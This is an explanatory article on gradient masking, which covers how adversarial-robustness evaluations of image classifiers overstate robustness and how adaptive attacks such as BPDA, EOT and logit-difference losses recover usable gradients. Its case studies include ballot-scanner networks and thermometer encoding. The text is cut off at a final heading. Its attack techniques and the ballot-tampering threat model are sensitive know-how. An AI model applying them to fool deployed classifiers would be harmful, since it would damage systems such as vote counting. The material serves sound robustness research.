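# How gradient masking makes machine learning models look more robust than they are

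## What gradient masking is and how it misleads an attack

Gradient masking occurs when a machine learning model's gradients are useless for finding inputs that fool it, even though such inputs exist. A gradient here lists how fast the model's error would grow if each part of the input changed a little. Researchers usually measure how hard a model is to fool by trying to fool it, and most of their strong methods use the gradient to decide how to change the input. If the gradient is zero, wrong or too noisy to follow, those methods fail, and the model gets a higher robustness score than it would against a different method. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers.

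An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong. The usual example is a photograph of a panda that a classifier labels a gibbon after a small, calculated change to the pixels. The term has no single agreed meaning, and Goodfellow (2018), who coined it, prefers a definition that includes any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake. Robustness tests need a narrower definition, since an attacker with no limits could swap the panda for a picture of a gibbon. The tester therefore sets a budget, written ε (epsilon), which is the largest change the attacker may make. The ℓ∞ norm measures this as the largest change to any one pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.031 lets the attacker change every pixel by up to about eight of its 256 brightness levels. The ℓ2 norm measures the overall Euclidean length of the change.

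### Attacking a model is a search for the highest loss

For an input x with correct label y, the network produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities. The loss L grows as the probability of the correct class falls. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) expresses robustness as two nested problems. The inner problem is the attack, which is to find the change δ within the budget that makes the loss largest.

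max L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The outer problem is to choose model weights that make this maximum small on average over the data. Adversarial training addresses this problem by training the model on adversarial examples that an attack finds as training proceeds.

Robust accuracy uses the same inner problem, but with a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. An input counts as robust if the maximum loss is 0, meaning that no allowed change produces a wrong answer, and robust accuracy is the share of such inputs. Nobody can check every δ for a large network. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) points out that finding the exact optimum is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Some models have certified robustness, a mathematical proof that no change within the budget alters the answer. Other models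 are tested with an attack, which searches for a change that produces a wrong answer. Finding one proves that the input isn't robust, but the attack can miss changes that exist, so any robust accuracy measured this way is an upper bound on the true figure.

The usual search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It is a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its weights and gradients. Each step is

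xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) ]

where xₜ is the altered input after t steps and ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss, one slope per pixel. The sign function throws away the steepness and keeps the direction, so that each pixel with a nonzero slope moves by the same amount, the step size α. The projection Π then pulls any pixel that has strayed too far back to the edge of the budget. PGD commonly starts from a random point within the budget. It also uses the cross-entropy loss (the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability), because the 0-or-1 loss is flat nearly everywhere and a flat function gives the attack nothing to climb. A single step of size ε from the original input is an older and cheaper attack, the fast gradient sign method.

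A rough calculation shows why attackers rely on the gradient. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 numbers. Suppose that changing any one of them by a small fixed amount moves a class score up or down by one unit. An attacker who uses the gradient to choose the direction of every change can shift the score by 3,072 units. With random directions, most of the changes cancel, and the typical shift is about 55 units, the square root of 3,072. The gradient therefore makes the shift about 55 times larger, and this factor grows with image size.

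There is decent evidence that PGD searches well when the gradient is sound. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, though they allowed that isolated higher peaks might exist. But the networks they tested, both ordinary and adversarially trained, were all differentiable from end to end, so the result doesn't justify trusting PGD on a model whose gradient is broken.

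### A staircase in front of a classifier

In a simplified case, an image is a single number, x, and a classifier answers B when x exceeds 0.53 and A otherwise. The input is 0.50, and the correct answer is A. The attacker has a budget of 0.05, so it can change the input to anything from 0.45 to 0.55. The decision boundary, where the answer flips, is only 0.03 away from the input.

To give PGD a nonzero gradient, let the probability of B be the smooth curve 1/(1 + exp(−100(x − 0.53))). At 0.50 the model gives A a probability of 95%, and the loss rises with x at a slope of about 4.7. With a step size of 0.01, PGD moves to 0.51, 0.52, 0.53 and 0.54, and at 0.54 the model predicts B.

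Suppose a defender replaces x with floor(50x)/50 before passing it to the classifier. This rounds x down to the nearest multiple of 0.02, so every input from 0.50 up to just below 0.52 becomes 0.50. By the chain rule, the slope of the whole system is the classifier's slope multiplied by the slope of the rounding function. The rounding function is flat except at its jumps, where its slope is undefined. The input 0.50 is at a jump, but standard software returns a slope of zero there too, so the product is 4.7 times 0. Because the sign of zero is zero, PGD started at 0.50 stays there however many steps it takes, and the tester records the input as robust.

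But 0.55 is within the budget. The classifier rounds 50 × 0.55 = 27.5 down to 27, divides by 50 to get 0.54, and outputs B.

The staircase did move the nearest mistake farther away, from 0.03 to 0.04, because the classifier now answers B from 0.54 upwards instead of from just above 0.53. A tester who trusted the failed attack would conclude that the nearest mistake was more than 0.05 away.

A random start would have made the attack succeed about one time in ten, because the stretch from 0.54 to 0.55 is a tenth of the allowed interval. The odds are this good mostly because the example has only one dimension. With thousands of pixels, random moves cancel, as in the calculation above, so guessing is a much poorer substitute for a gradient.

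Quantized networks, which save memory by storing and computing with a small set of rounded values, behave much like the staircase. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026), a survey of security in language models that run on local devices, describes the same flat derivative in these networks and calls the resulting protection a false sense of security. An attacker can develop the attack on a smooth, full-precision version of the network and then use it on the rounded one.

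### Where the term comes from

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term "gradient masking" and described this way around it. The attacker in the paper can query the target model but not inspect it. The attacker starts with a small set of inputs, such as ten images of each handwritten digit, queries the target for their labels, and trains a substitute model on the results. The attacker then shifts each input slightly along the substitute's gradient, queries the target for labels for the new points, and trains the substitute again. After a few rounds, the two models have similar decision boundaries. The attacker then computes adversarial examples on the substitute, whose gradients are available, and submits them to the target. This is called a transfer attack because the examples are built on one model and used against another.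 It succeeded in 84.24% of attempts against a network hosted by the company MetaMind.

Near the end of the paper, the team used the term "gradient masking" for defenses that leave a model without useful gradients. Their example was replacing a neural network with a nearest neighbor classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training image. They then tested two defenses that people took more seriously.

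One was adversarial training, in the fast version that trains on single-step attacks. With a training budget of 0.15, the direct attack on the model at a budget of 0.3 succeeded 10.12% of the time. The same attack, computed on the substitute and then applied to the model, succeeded 38.54% of the time. The direct attack should have done at least as well, because an attacker who can see the weights can always ignore them. The most likely explanation is that the model's own gradient misled the direct attack. When the team trained with a budget of 0.3 instead, the gap nearly closed, with the direct attack succeeding 0.91% of the time and the transferred one 1.31%. They concluded that training against larger changes had produced real resistance, though both low figures come from a single-step attack and a stronger one might have raised them.

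The other was defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the class probabilities that a first network outputs, making the second network's responses smoother. The direct single-step attack failed against it, but the substitute attack succeeded at every setting the researchers tried. They suggested that distillation shrinks the gradients very close to the training points, while the undistilled substitute still had gradients the attack could use.

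Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) offered a thought experiment in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* Most classifiers can report either probabilities ("99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat") or just the most likely class ("airplane"). If a defender switches a model from the first to the second, its gradient disappears, because a tiny change to the picture no longer changes the output. The attacker loses information that helped find the model's errors, but the model still mistakes all the same pictures for cats. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016), which Papernot wrote with other co-authors, had already concluded that a transfer attack can get past any defense that interferes with the search for adversarial examples without fixing the underlying errors. That claim is a bit too strong, because transfer attacks sometimes fail for other reasons, such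 as a poor substitute model.

### Masking that training produces and masking that designers build in

Nobody designed adversarial training or distillation to hide gradients. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) says that learning algorithms apparently arrive at gradient masking fairly easily when trained to resist attack without more specific instructions.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) explains how training against a single-step attack can produce gradient masking. This training lowers the loss at whichever point the attack picks. The loss there can fall because the model becomes correct throughout the budget, or because its loss surface develops sharp curves close to each training image, so that the single step lands somewhere harmless. Tramèr and colleagues found these curves in an Inception v3 image classifier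 that Kurakin and others had earlier adversarially trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection.

The single-step attack caused an error rate of 26.6% when it used the network's own gradient, and 36.3% when it was computed on a different, undefended network. The network's own gradient was larger than normal, with an average size of 0.17 against 0.10 in an ordinary Inception v3, but it pointed in a poor direction for the attack. Taking a small random step before computing the gradient, enough to leave the region around the image where the loss curves sharply, made the direct attack much stronger.

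In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) distinguish this learned masking from masking that necessarily follows from a defense's design. They call the second kind obfuscated gradients. The staircase is an example, because rounding has a zero derivative whatever the model's weights are. They studied nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, all of which were claimed, without proof, to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partially. In the slides for their talk, they answered the objection that this was just gradient masking under a new name by saying that, if it were, seven of nine defenses would hardly have depended on it.

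They sorted obfuscated gradients into three types.

Gradients are *shattered* when they do not exist or are incorrect. This can result from numerical error or from an operation with no usable derivative, such as rounding or thermometer encoding (which rewrites each pixel as a row of zeros and ones). Athalye and colleagues also use the term for differentiable operations when following their gradient does not lead to a high loss.

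*Stochastic gradients* vary from one evaluation to the next because the defense is random. It might resize the image by a random amount or switch off random units in the network. Each gradient the attacker computes is therefore for a version of the model that will probably not recur.

*Vanishing and exploding gradients* shrink towards zero or grow without limit as they pass back through a long computation. They typically come from a defense that runs a network repeatedly, feeding each output back in as the next input. Purification, which passes an input through a generative model to remove a possible attack before classifying it, sometimes works this way. The gradient of such a loop is a product of many factors. Fifty factors of one half multiply to about 10⁻¹⁵, and fifty factors of two to about 10¹⁵.

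A defense can suffer from more than one of these, and only partly from each. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) looks for ways to measure how much masking a network has, rather than whether it has any.

### Getting a usable gradient back

Athalye and colleagues answered shattered gradients with backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The attacker runs the real defense g forwards and swaps in a smooth stand-in only when computing the gradient. Many defenses change the input very little, so that g(x) ≈ x, and then the simplest stand-in is "no change", whose derivative is 1:

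∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at the point g(x)

where f is the classifier behind the defense. On the staircase this turns 4.7 × 0 into 4.7 × 1. PGD walks from 0.50 to 0.54, and the real, rounded classifier answers B. The approximate gradient is slightly wrong at each step, so the attack often needs more steps. Keeping the real defense in the forward pass turned out to matter a good deal: with the stand-in in both directions, the attack on some defenses became many times weaker or failed altogether.

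For stochastic gradients they used expectation over transformation, or EOT. If the defense applies a random transformation t before the classifier, the attacker averages the gradient over k draws:

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) · Σ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x))

The random part of the average shrinks with the square root of k, leaving the direction that works across most draws. Neither BPDA nor EOT enlarges the budget or weakens the defense, so if accuracy collapses under them, the adversarial examples already existed during the original test. The size of the successful change shows how close the decision boundary was. Attacks like these, designed for a particular defense using knowledge of how it works, are called adaptive attacks.

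Other attacks don't use the defended model's gradient. A transfer attack on the staircase would use the plain classifier as its substitute and push x to 0.55. Stopping at 0.535, just past the substitute's boundary, would fail because the staircase rounds that back to 0.52. Gradient-free attacks only query the model's outputs. Some estimate slopes by finite differences, comparing the loss at two nearby points. On the staircase, the points 0.47 and 0.53 show an upward slope, but points a thousandth apart usually fall on the same step and give a slope of zero. Others use only the final label, and *Security and Privacy Issues in Deep Learning* (2018) describes these as less sensitive to masking. The Square attack changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help. AutoAttack, a standard package, combines several gradient attacks with the Square attack and counts an input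 as robust only if all of them fail.

Comparing attacks can expose masking before anyone has an adaptive attack. Athalye and colleagues list results that would be surprising if the gradient were sound: a single step beats many steps, a transfer or gradient-free attack beats a white-box one, random sampling finds adversarial examples that PGD missed, or a larger perturbation budget brings no more success. *Keep It Real* (2025), a study of defenses that compress an image before classifying it, replaced the gradient of one compression model with random noise and ran the attack again. The results were comparable, so the real gradient had contributed almost nothing to the attack.

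A check that finds no sign of masking is harder to interpret than one that does. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes its own defense, compares the computed gradient with finite-difference slopes in ten random directions per image. It reports close agreement and gradients of normal size, and presents these results as evidence against masking. The check catches a gradient that is missing or miscalculated. But its largest step is 0.01 in Euclidean length, spread over the whole image, so it tests the gradient only very close to the input. The network that Tramèr and colleagues examined also had a gradient of normal size, and its problem was that the loss surface curved away a short distance farther out.

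## Ballot readers whose gradient rounds to zero

A classifier can lose its gradient even when no one has added a defense. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary networks to tell marked ballot bubbles from blank ones, then attacked them with standard white-box methods. Some attacks failed even when they were allowed to change the images so much that they should have succeeded every time. The networks' confidence in their answers was so high that the computer rounded the gradient to zero.

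Most American voters fill in bubbles on a paper ballot, and a scanner decides which bubbles hold a mark. Mahmood and colleagues considered a dishonest ballot printer who adds a faint pattern to an empty bubble, so that the voter sees a blank but the scanner counts a vote. This attacker could realistically know the model, because the current voluntary guidelines for voting systems require vendors to publish how their machines classify marks. The team trained its own networks and did not try to copy any vendor's product.

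Each image was 40 by 50 pixels. One dataset, Gray-B, held 42,679 grayscale scans of bubbles that were clearly blank or filled. A second, Gray-C, added 423,703 artificial "swatches", random patterns about as dark as the threshold at which an optical scanner reads a bubble as marked. The team trained six kinds of classifier on each dataset, from a linear support vector machine (SVM) with 2,001 parameters to vision transformers with more than 56 million. Masking was clearest in SimpleCNN, a small convolutional network with about 29,000 parameters, and ResNet-20, a deeper one with about 568,000. Both classified more than 99.9% of ordinary bubbles correctly.

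### How confidence shrinks the gradient

Each network outputs two logits, z₁ for "marked" and z₂ for "blank". The softmax probabilities are pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂)), and the cross-entropy loss for the correct class y is

L = −log p_y = −z_y + log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂))

To get the gradient, differentiate the two terms separately. The first contributes −1 for the correct class and 0 for the other. The second contributes exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum, which is just pᵢ. The gradient at the logits is therefore the softmax output minus the label:

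∂L/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − yᵢ

where yᵢ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. For a marked bubble the label is (1, 0). If q is the probability that the network gives to the wrong answer, "blank", the gradient at the logits is (−q, q), and the chain rule carries it back to the pixels:

∇ₓL = q · ∇ₓ(z₂ − z₁)

The second factor gives the direction that turns a mark into a blank, and q sets only the gradient's length. A more confident network has a shorter gradient that points the same way. In exact arithmetic, the shorter length wouldn't affect PGD, since PGD uses only the gradient's sign.

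Computers don't use exact arithmetic, and Mahmood and colleagues worked through two swatches to show what happens. Both belong to the "marked" class and look much alike. For swatch B, ResNet-20 gave logits of 18.516 and −18.059, a gap of 36.575, so

q = 1 / (1 + exp(36.575)) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶

For swatch A the logits were 49.218 and −48.582. The gap is 97.800, and q is about 3.4 × 10⁻⁴³.

The smallest positive number that the 32-bit format stores at full precision is about 1.18 × 10⁻³⁸. Subnormal numbers extend the range down to about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, with fewer accurate digits as they get smaller. Swatch B's gradient of 10⁻¹⁶ is far above both limits, so its sign is still +1 and PGD takes a full step.

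Swatch A's value falls between the two limits. The team reports that it underflowed to zero, but the 32-bit standard alone doesn't quite explain this, because 3.4 × 10⁻⁴³ is still about 240 times the smallest subnormal number. There are two likely reasons it became zero anyway. Much hardware and software replaces subnormal numbers with zero to save time. Backpropagation also keeps multiplying the value as it works back towards the pixels, and a single factor of 1/500 would round it to zero. Once the gradient is zero at one layer, it is zero at every layer before it. PGD then stays where it is, as it did on the staircase.

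In a two-class network, q can round to zero once the logits are about 87 apart, and beyond about 104 it is too small to store even as a subnormal number.

Swatch B's gradient has a milder defect. The nearest 32-bit number below 1 is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ away, so p₁ rounds to exactly 1 and p₁ − 1 becomes 0. The computed gradient at the logits is (0, q) when it should be (−q, q). The attack can still move, but it follows only the slope of the "blank" score, not the "marked" score, so its direction may not be the best one.

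The team's software, PyTorch, runs convolutions by default in TensorFloat-32, a format with the same range as ordinary 32-bit numbers but fewer digits. Mahmood and colleagues suspect that this makes zero gradients more common, though their hand calculation shows that ordinary 32-bit numbers are enough to produce them. They did not test 64-bit numbers, which can be as small as about 10⁻³⁰⁸ and would easily hold swatch A's q.

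Training on an easy task naturally produces large logits. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, it can still lower its loss by scaling up all its logits, and the cross-entropy loss puts no limit on their size. Defensive distillation produces large logits in a different way. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) measured an average total logit size of 482 in a distilled network, against 5.8 in an undistilled one.

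### Accuracy that rises with the budget

To count the zeros, the team ran PGD for 20 steps with a budget of 0.031 on 500 marked and 500 blank bubbles that the network had classified correctly. For the ResNet-20 trained on Gray-B, the first gradient was exactly zero on all 1,000 images. For SimpleCNN trained on Gray-B, it was zero on all 500 marks and none of the blanks. The average probability that SimpleCNN gave to the wrong answer on blanks was about 10⁻²¹, well within the 32-bit range. Training on Gray-C instead left SimpleCNN's count almost unchanged, with zero gradients on 498 marks and no blanks, but reduced ResNet-20's to 23 marks and 156 blanks. The SVM had no zero gradients on these bubbles.

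Mahmood and colleagues then measured robust accuracy with Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced APGD as part of AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Mahmood and colleagues ran it once with the cross-entropy loss and once with a loss based on the difference between the logits.

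| Network, training data and loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, Gray-C, cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| ResNet-20, Gray-C, logit difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, Gray-B, cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-20, Gray-B, logit difference | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 92.1% | 50.0% | 0% |
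| SimpleCNN, Gray-C, cross-entropy | 100% | 82.5% | 50.0% | 49.8% | 49.8% | 50.0% |
| SimpleCNN, Gray-C, logit difference | 100% | 82.4% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first row can't be a true measure of robustness, because the apparent accuracy climbs from 16.8% to 64.7% as the budget grows from 4/255 to 16/255. Every change allowed at the smaller budget is also allowed at the larger one, so a larger budget can only help the attacker. The third row is also impossible. A budget of 255/255 lets the attacker replace the whole picture, including replacing a filled bubble with an empty one, so any classifier that recognises both must score 0%.

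*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) uses similar reasoning against a defense that had reported nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn any picture uniform grey. According to the paper, the suspected cause is that the defense's code applied a logarithm, softmax and then another logarithm, which is numerically unstable.

Mahmood and colleagues attribute the rising accuracy to the difficulty of estimating gradients on these datasets. The step size probably contributes. APGD's first step is twice the budget, so with a larger budget it can skip past nearby images that the network misclassifies and land where the network's confidence is again so high that the gradient is zero. Results from other attacks on the same network fit this explanation. Plain PGD left 16.6% of images correctly classified at every budget from 4/255 to 255/255, close to the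 17.9% that started with a zero gradient in the separate count. PGD seems to have made the network misclassify almost every image that started with a nonzero gradient. The single-step fast gradient sign method left 72.1% correctly classified at 4/255.

The single-step attack reduced the accuracy of the ResNet-20 trained on Gray-B to 0% at 255/255, even though the attack used the cross-entropy loss and should have had no gradient to follow. The team notes this exception but doesn't explain it.

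### A loss that skips the softmax

Croce and Hein designed the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss to avoid this kind of failure. It is

DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − max z_j) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎), with the maximum over all classes j other than y

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. The numerator measures how far the correct class is ahead of its nearest rival, and the loss becomes positive only when the network gets the answer wrong. The denominator cancels the scale, so that multiplying every logit by 100 leaves the loss unchanged.

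A ballot reader has only two classes and therefore no third-largest logit. Mahmood and colleagues dropped the denominator and kept the numerator, which for a marked bubble gives

L = z₂ − z₁, with gradient ∇ₓL = ∇ₓ(z₂ − z₁)

This is the cross-entropy gradient without the factor q. On swatch A the gradient at the logits is (−1, 1), where cross-entropy gave (0, 0). The loss uses no exponential, so nothing can underflow, and neither part of the gradient is lost in a subtraction from 1. It is essentially the loss that Carlini and Wagner proposed in 2016. Without the denominator it depends on the scale of the logits, and Croce and Hein warn that extreme rescaling could in principle mask it too. The loss worked as intended on the ballot networks.

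Croce and Hein had shown the same problem in a network trained to resist attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Nearly every entry of its gradient was zero, and 100 steps of PGD found few adversarial examples. Croce and Hein divided the logits by 10, 100 and 1,000, which keeps them in the same order and so cannot change any prediction. With smaller logits, fewer entries of the gradient were zero, and PGD found many more adversarial examples.

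On digital ballot images, the new loss had its largest effect on the ResNet-20 trained on Gray-C, whose accuracy at 16/255 fell from 64.7% to 0%. When the team printed blank bubbles with the attack pattern, scanned them and passed them through a denoising network, ResNet-20 still read 96.2% of them correctly at 16/255. The printer's dithering, the dots it uses to imitate grey, had destroyed much of the pattern. Other models did worse after printing and scanning, with 13.6% for CaiT, one of the transformers, and 0% for the SVM. The team did not account for the denoiser when computing these attacks. An attack that did might work better, unless the denoiser also masked the gradient.

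Even a slightly inflated robustness score can matter in a close election. Mahmood and colleagues consider a race with a two-point margin in which 12% of voters leave the contest blank. The loser comes out ahead if every ballot carries the pattern, the pattern works one time in ten, and 30% of voters whose ballots then show two votes submit them anyway. A robust accuracy of 90% would look excellent by the field's usual standards, but it would not prevent the attack from changing this result.

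### Some of the robustness was real

Some models also resisted attacks that used the logit-difference loss. The SVM and SimpleCNN trained on Gray-B kept 100% accuracy under both losses up to a budget of 32/255, and CaiT did so up to 16/255. SimpleCNN's cross-entropy result is little evidence of robustness because the gradient was zero on every mark, but the logit-difference loss didn't have that problem.

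The SVM result is the most convincing. In a linear classifier, each pixel affects the score at the same rate everywhere, so the most damaging change pushes every pixel to its limit in the direction of its slope. A sign-based attack does this whenever the gradient is nonzero. Its failure at 32/255 is therefore close to a proof that no change within that limit would fool the SVM on the images tested. For the deeper networks, a successful change may exist that the attack didn't find.

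The ResNet-20 trained on Gray-B had both masking and robustness. Its gradient was zero on all 1,000 images, yet it still scored 100% at 8/255 and 99.5% at 16/255 when the attack had a usable gradient. Masking raised its measured accuracy mainly at larger budgets. At 64/255, it scored 100% against the attack using cross-entropy and 50% against the one using the logit difference. The Gray-C version had far fewer zero gradients but almost no robustness. The number of zero gradients therefore shows that an attack is unreliable, but not how far the reported accuracy is from the true accuracy.

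The training data probably explain why the Gray-B networks resisted small changes. A filled bubble and an empty one differ greatly, and a network that has seen only those can put its decision boundary anywhere in the wide space between them. The swatches force it to make finer distinctions, which can bring the boundary closer to ordinary blank bubbles. But VGG-16, another convolutional network, was more robust after training on Gray-C. The networks trained on Gray-B also classified fewer than 80% of images correctly once the test included swatches. Real ballots contain checkmarks, crosses and half-filled bubbles, so an election office could hardly accept such low accuracy in exchange for robustness.

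### Networks that researchers saturated on purpose

Eight years earlier, a similar rounding problem had affected a deliberate defense. *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (Nayebi and Ganguli, 2017) based the defense on dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives signals. Parts of a dendrite behave like switches, either far below their threshold or far above it, so a small disturbance does not easily get through. Nayebi and Ganguli added a training penalty that pushed a network's units to saturate, meaning to operate in the flat parts of their response curves, where a small change to the input hardly changes the output.

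The results on handwritten digits looked excellent. With a budget of 0.25, the fast gradient sign method cut the accuracy of an ordinary network of sigmoid units (whose output follows an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1) from 97.6% to 0%. The saturated version fell only from 97.0% to 94.4%, even though it was not trained on adversarial examples. A network that was trained on them scored 81.7% under attack.

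The argument is weak because a flat response at one input doesn't imply a flat response everywhere within the perturbation budget. A sigmoid unit is flat at both ends but rises from 0 to 1 between them.

Rounding also affects sigmoid units sooner than softmax. The slope of a sigmoid with output s is s(1 − s). If the unit's input is 20, s differs from 1 by about 2 × 10⁻⁹, so 32-bit arithmetic stores it as exactly 1, and the slope becomes 1 × 0 = 0. This happens for inputs above about 17.

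In *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, Brendel and Bethge (2017) trained their own saturated networks and examined the gradients. In the sigmoid network, more than 98% of the gradient entries were exactly zero, compared with none in an ordinary network, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than normal. For 97.9% of images, every entry was zero, so the fast gradient sign method returned the image unchanged. On the few images with a nonzero gradient, the method succeeded 62% of the time.

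Brendel and Bethge made the sigmoids less steep while computing the gradient, then tested the resulting image on the original network. The sigmoid network's accuracy under attack dropped from 96.6% to 1.7%. In a second network, built from ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs), the softmax had saturated, much as in the ballot readers. Shrinking the last layer's activations reduced this network's accuracy from 98.0% to 8.4%. Brendel and Bethge didn't have Nayebi and Ganguli's code, so they couldn't rule out differences between their networks and the originals. They reasonably concluded only that nobody had yet shown the original robustness to be more than a numerical effect.

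The two networks needed different repairs because the zeros arose in different places. A logit-difference loss helps when softmax causes the zero. If a hidden sigmoid layer causes it, changing the loss doesn't help, because the gradient from the new loss is still multiplied by zero at that layer.

A gradient that rounds to zero produces no error message. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, describes how this affects CLEVER, a score that estimates robustness from the size of gradients at random points near an input. If saturated units make those gradients round to zero, CLEVER gives the network a high score, and the user cannot tell from the score whether the network is robust or the arithmetic has failed.

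Very high confidence is one possible warning sign. *SOAR* (2020) found that two versions of its proposed training method had an average top probability of at least 99.98% on the test images, compared with 98.11% for standard training and 70.33% for adversarial training. It suggests that such confidence could indicate gradient masking. However, an average of 99.99% doesn't show whether every gradient is small but usable or nearly all of them are zero. Counting exact zeros, as Brendel and Bethge and the ballot team did, is easy and more informative.

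### How often rounding matters

*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examines the problem in general. It separates underflow, which erases the gradient, from rounding, which only distorts it, and examines how much an attacker should rescale the logits to keep the error small. If the attacker multiplies the logits by c, the useful part of the gradient is proportional to c(1 − p), where p is the probability of the top class after rescaling. A large c pushes p towards 1, which makes 1 − p vanish, while a very small c shrinks the gradient directly. The best value lies in between, and Yu and colleagues recompute it at every step of the attack.

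With two classes, their formula rescales the logits to be about 1.28 apart. For swatch A, this requires dividing both logits by about 76. The probability of "blank" then rises from 3.4 × 10⁻⁴³ to about 0.22, and the gradient returns to an ordinary range.

They compared losses on 30 published models, running 100 steps of PGD with each loss. One CIFAR-10 model scored 79.12% under cross-entropy and 40.12% under the rescaled loss, so rounding probably accounted for about half of its apparent robustness. On the other 29, the rescaled loss lowered the score by less than four percentage points. Severe underflow therefore looks rare among these models, most of which come from research on adversarial training.

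Yu and colleagues treat the consistent improvement as evidence that floating-point error is a core weakness of cross-entropy, but the smaller gaps may have another cause. With more than two classes, rescaling also changes how much weight the attack gives to each wrong answer, which might improve its search even without rounding error. Running the ordinary loss with 64-bit numbers would help distinguish the two explanations.

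Gupta and Ajanthan (2020), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, found this phenomenon in binary networks, an extreme kind of quantized network whose weights can only be −1 or 1. Binary networks are designed for efficiency, not defense, so Mahmood and colleagues' later claim is too broad when they say that, to the best of their knowledge, they were the first to observe the phenomenon in classifiers without a defense. At a budget of 8/255, PGD reduced an ordinary VGG-16 network to 0.04% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while a version with binary weights and activations kept 78.01%. Restarting the attack from 20 random points reduced the binary version's accuracy to 59.26%.

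Gupta and Ajanthan traced part of the problem to the same p − y term, which is zero when softmax puts all its probability on the correct class. The binary weights made the problem worse by passing gradients back poorly through the layers. When they rescaled the logits before computing the loss, the attack succeeded almost every time. They had also run the usual checks for masking on a binary ResNet-18. Two results pointed to masking: more attack steps didn't help, and a transfer attack from an ordinary network beat the white-box attack. But accuracy fell normally as the perturbation budget grew, so a tester who relied on that check alone would have missed the problem.

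The ballot team's claim may still hold in a narrower form, for standard full-precision networks with standard training, like the ballot readers. Gupta and Ajanthan's networks had unusual weights, and Nayebi and Ganguli's were trained with a special penalty.

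## Thermometer encoding and other input transformations with no usable derivative

The ballot readers lost their gradient by accident, through their arithmetic. Several defenses from 2017 and 2018 deliberately put a rounding step, or something like one, in front of the classifier, so an attacker had no usable gradient from the start. For some designers this was a side effect of pursuing another goal, while others considered it the defense's main strength.

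### A row of digits for each pixel

Buckman, Roy and colleagues, in *Thermometer Encoding*, a paper from ICLR 2018, proposed turning each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones before the network receives it. With l levels, digit k of the code for a brightness x is

τ(x)ₖ = 1 if x > k/l, and 0 otherwise

With ten levels, a pixel value of 0.66 exceeds the first six, 0.1 to 0.6, so its code is 1111110000. A brighter pixel has more ones, like the rising column in a thermometer.

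The idea came from a theory about why adversarial examples exist. Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, had argued earlier that neural networks respond to their inputs in a largely linear way. A unit that multiplies a pixel by a weight w gains 0.03w whenever the pixel rises by 0.03, however bright it was before. Over thousands of pixels, these small gains add up to a large one. With the thermometer code, the unit has a separate weight for each digit and computes

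w₁τ(x)₁ + w₂τ(x)₂ + … + w_l τ(x)_l

With thermometer encoding, a network's response to brightness can be any step function, even one that rises and then falls. Buckman and colleagues expected this to break the network's linearity, and they presented evidence that networks with the encoding do learn less linear decision boundaries.

The code also has no usable gradient. Each digit jumps at its threshold k/l and is otherwise constant, so its derivative is undefined at the threshold and zero everywhere else. PGD therefore stays where it started, as it did on the staircase.

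Rounding alone gives less protection than one might expect. With ten levels and a budget of 0.031, a pixel of 0.66 can reach only 0.691, so its code stays the same, but a pixel of 0.68 can reach 0.711, which adds a seventh 1 to its code. If the pixels cover the brightness range evenly, an upward push of 0.031 carries 31% of them over a threshold. Each of those changes its code by one digit, which normally corresponds to a rise of 0.1. The average effect is 0.31 × 0.1 = 0.031, the same as without the code. As long as the network gives the digits similar weights, rounding does not weaken the attack overall if the attacker knows which way to push each pixel. But the attacker can no longer use the derivative to find that direction.

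### An attack on blended codes

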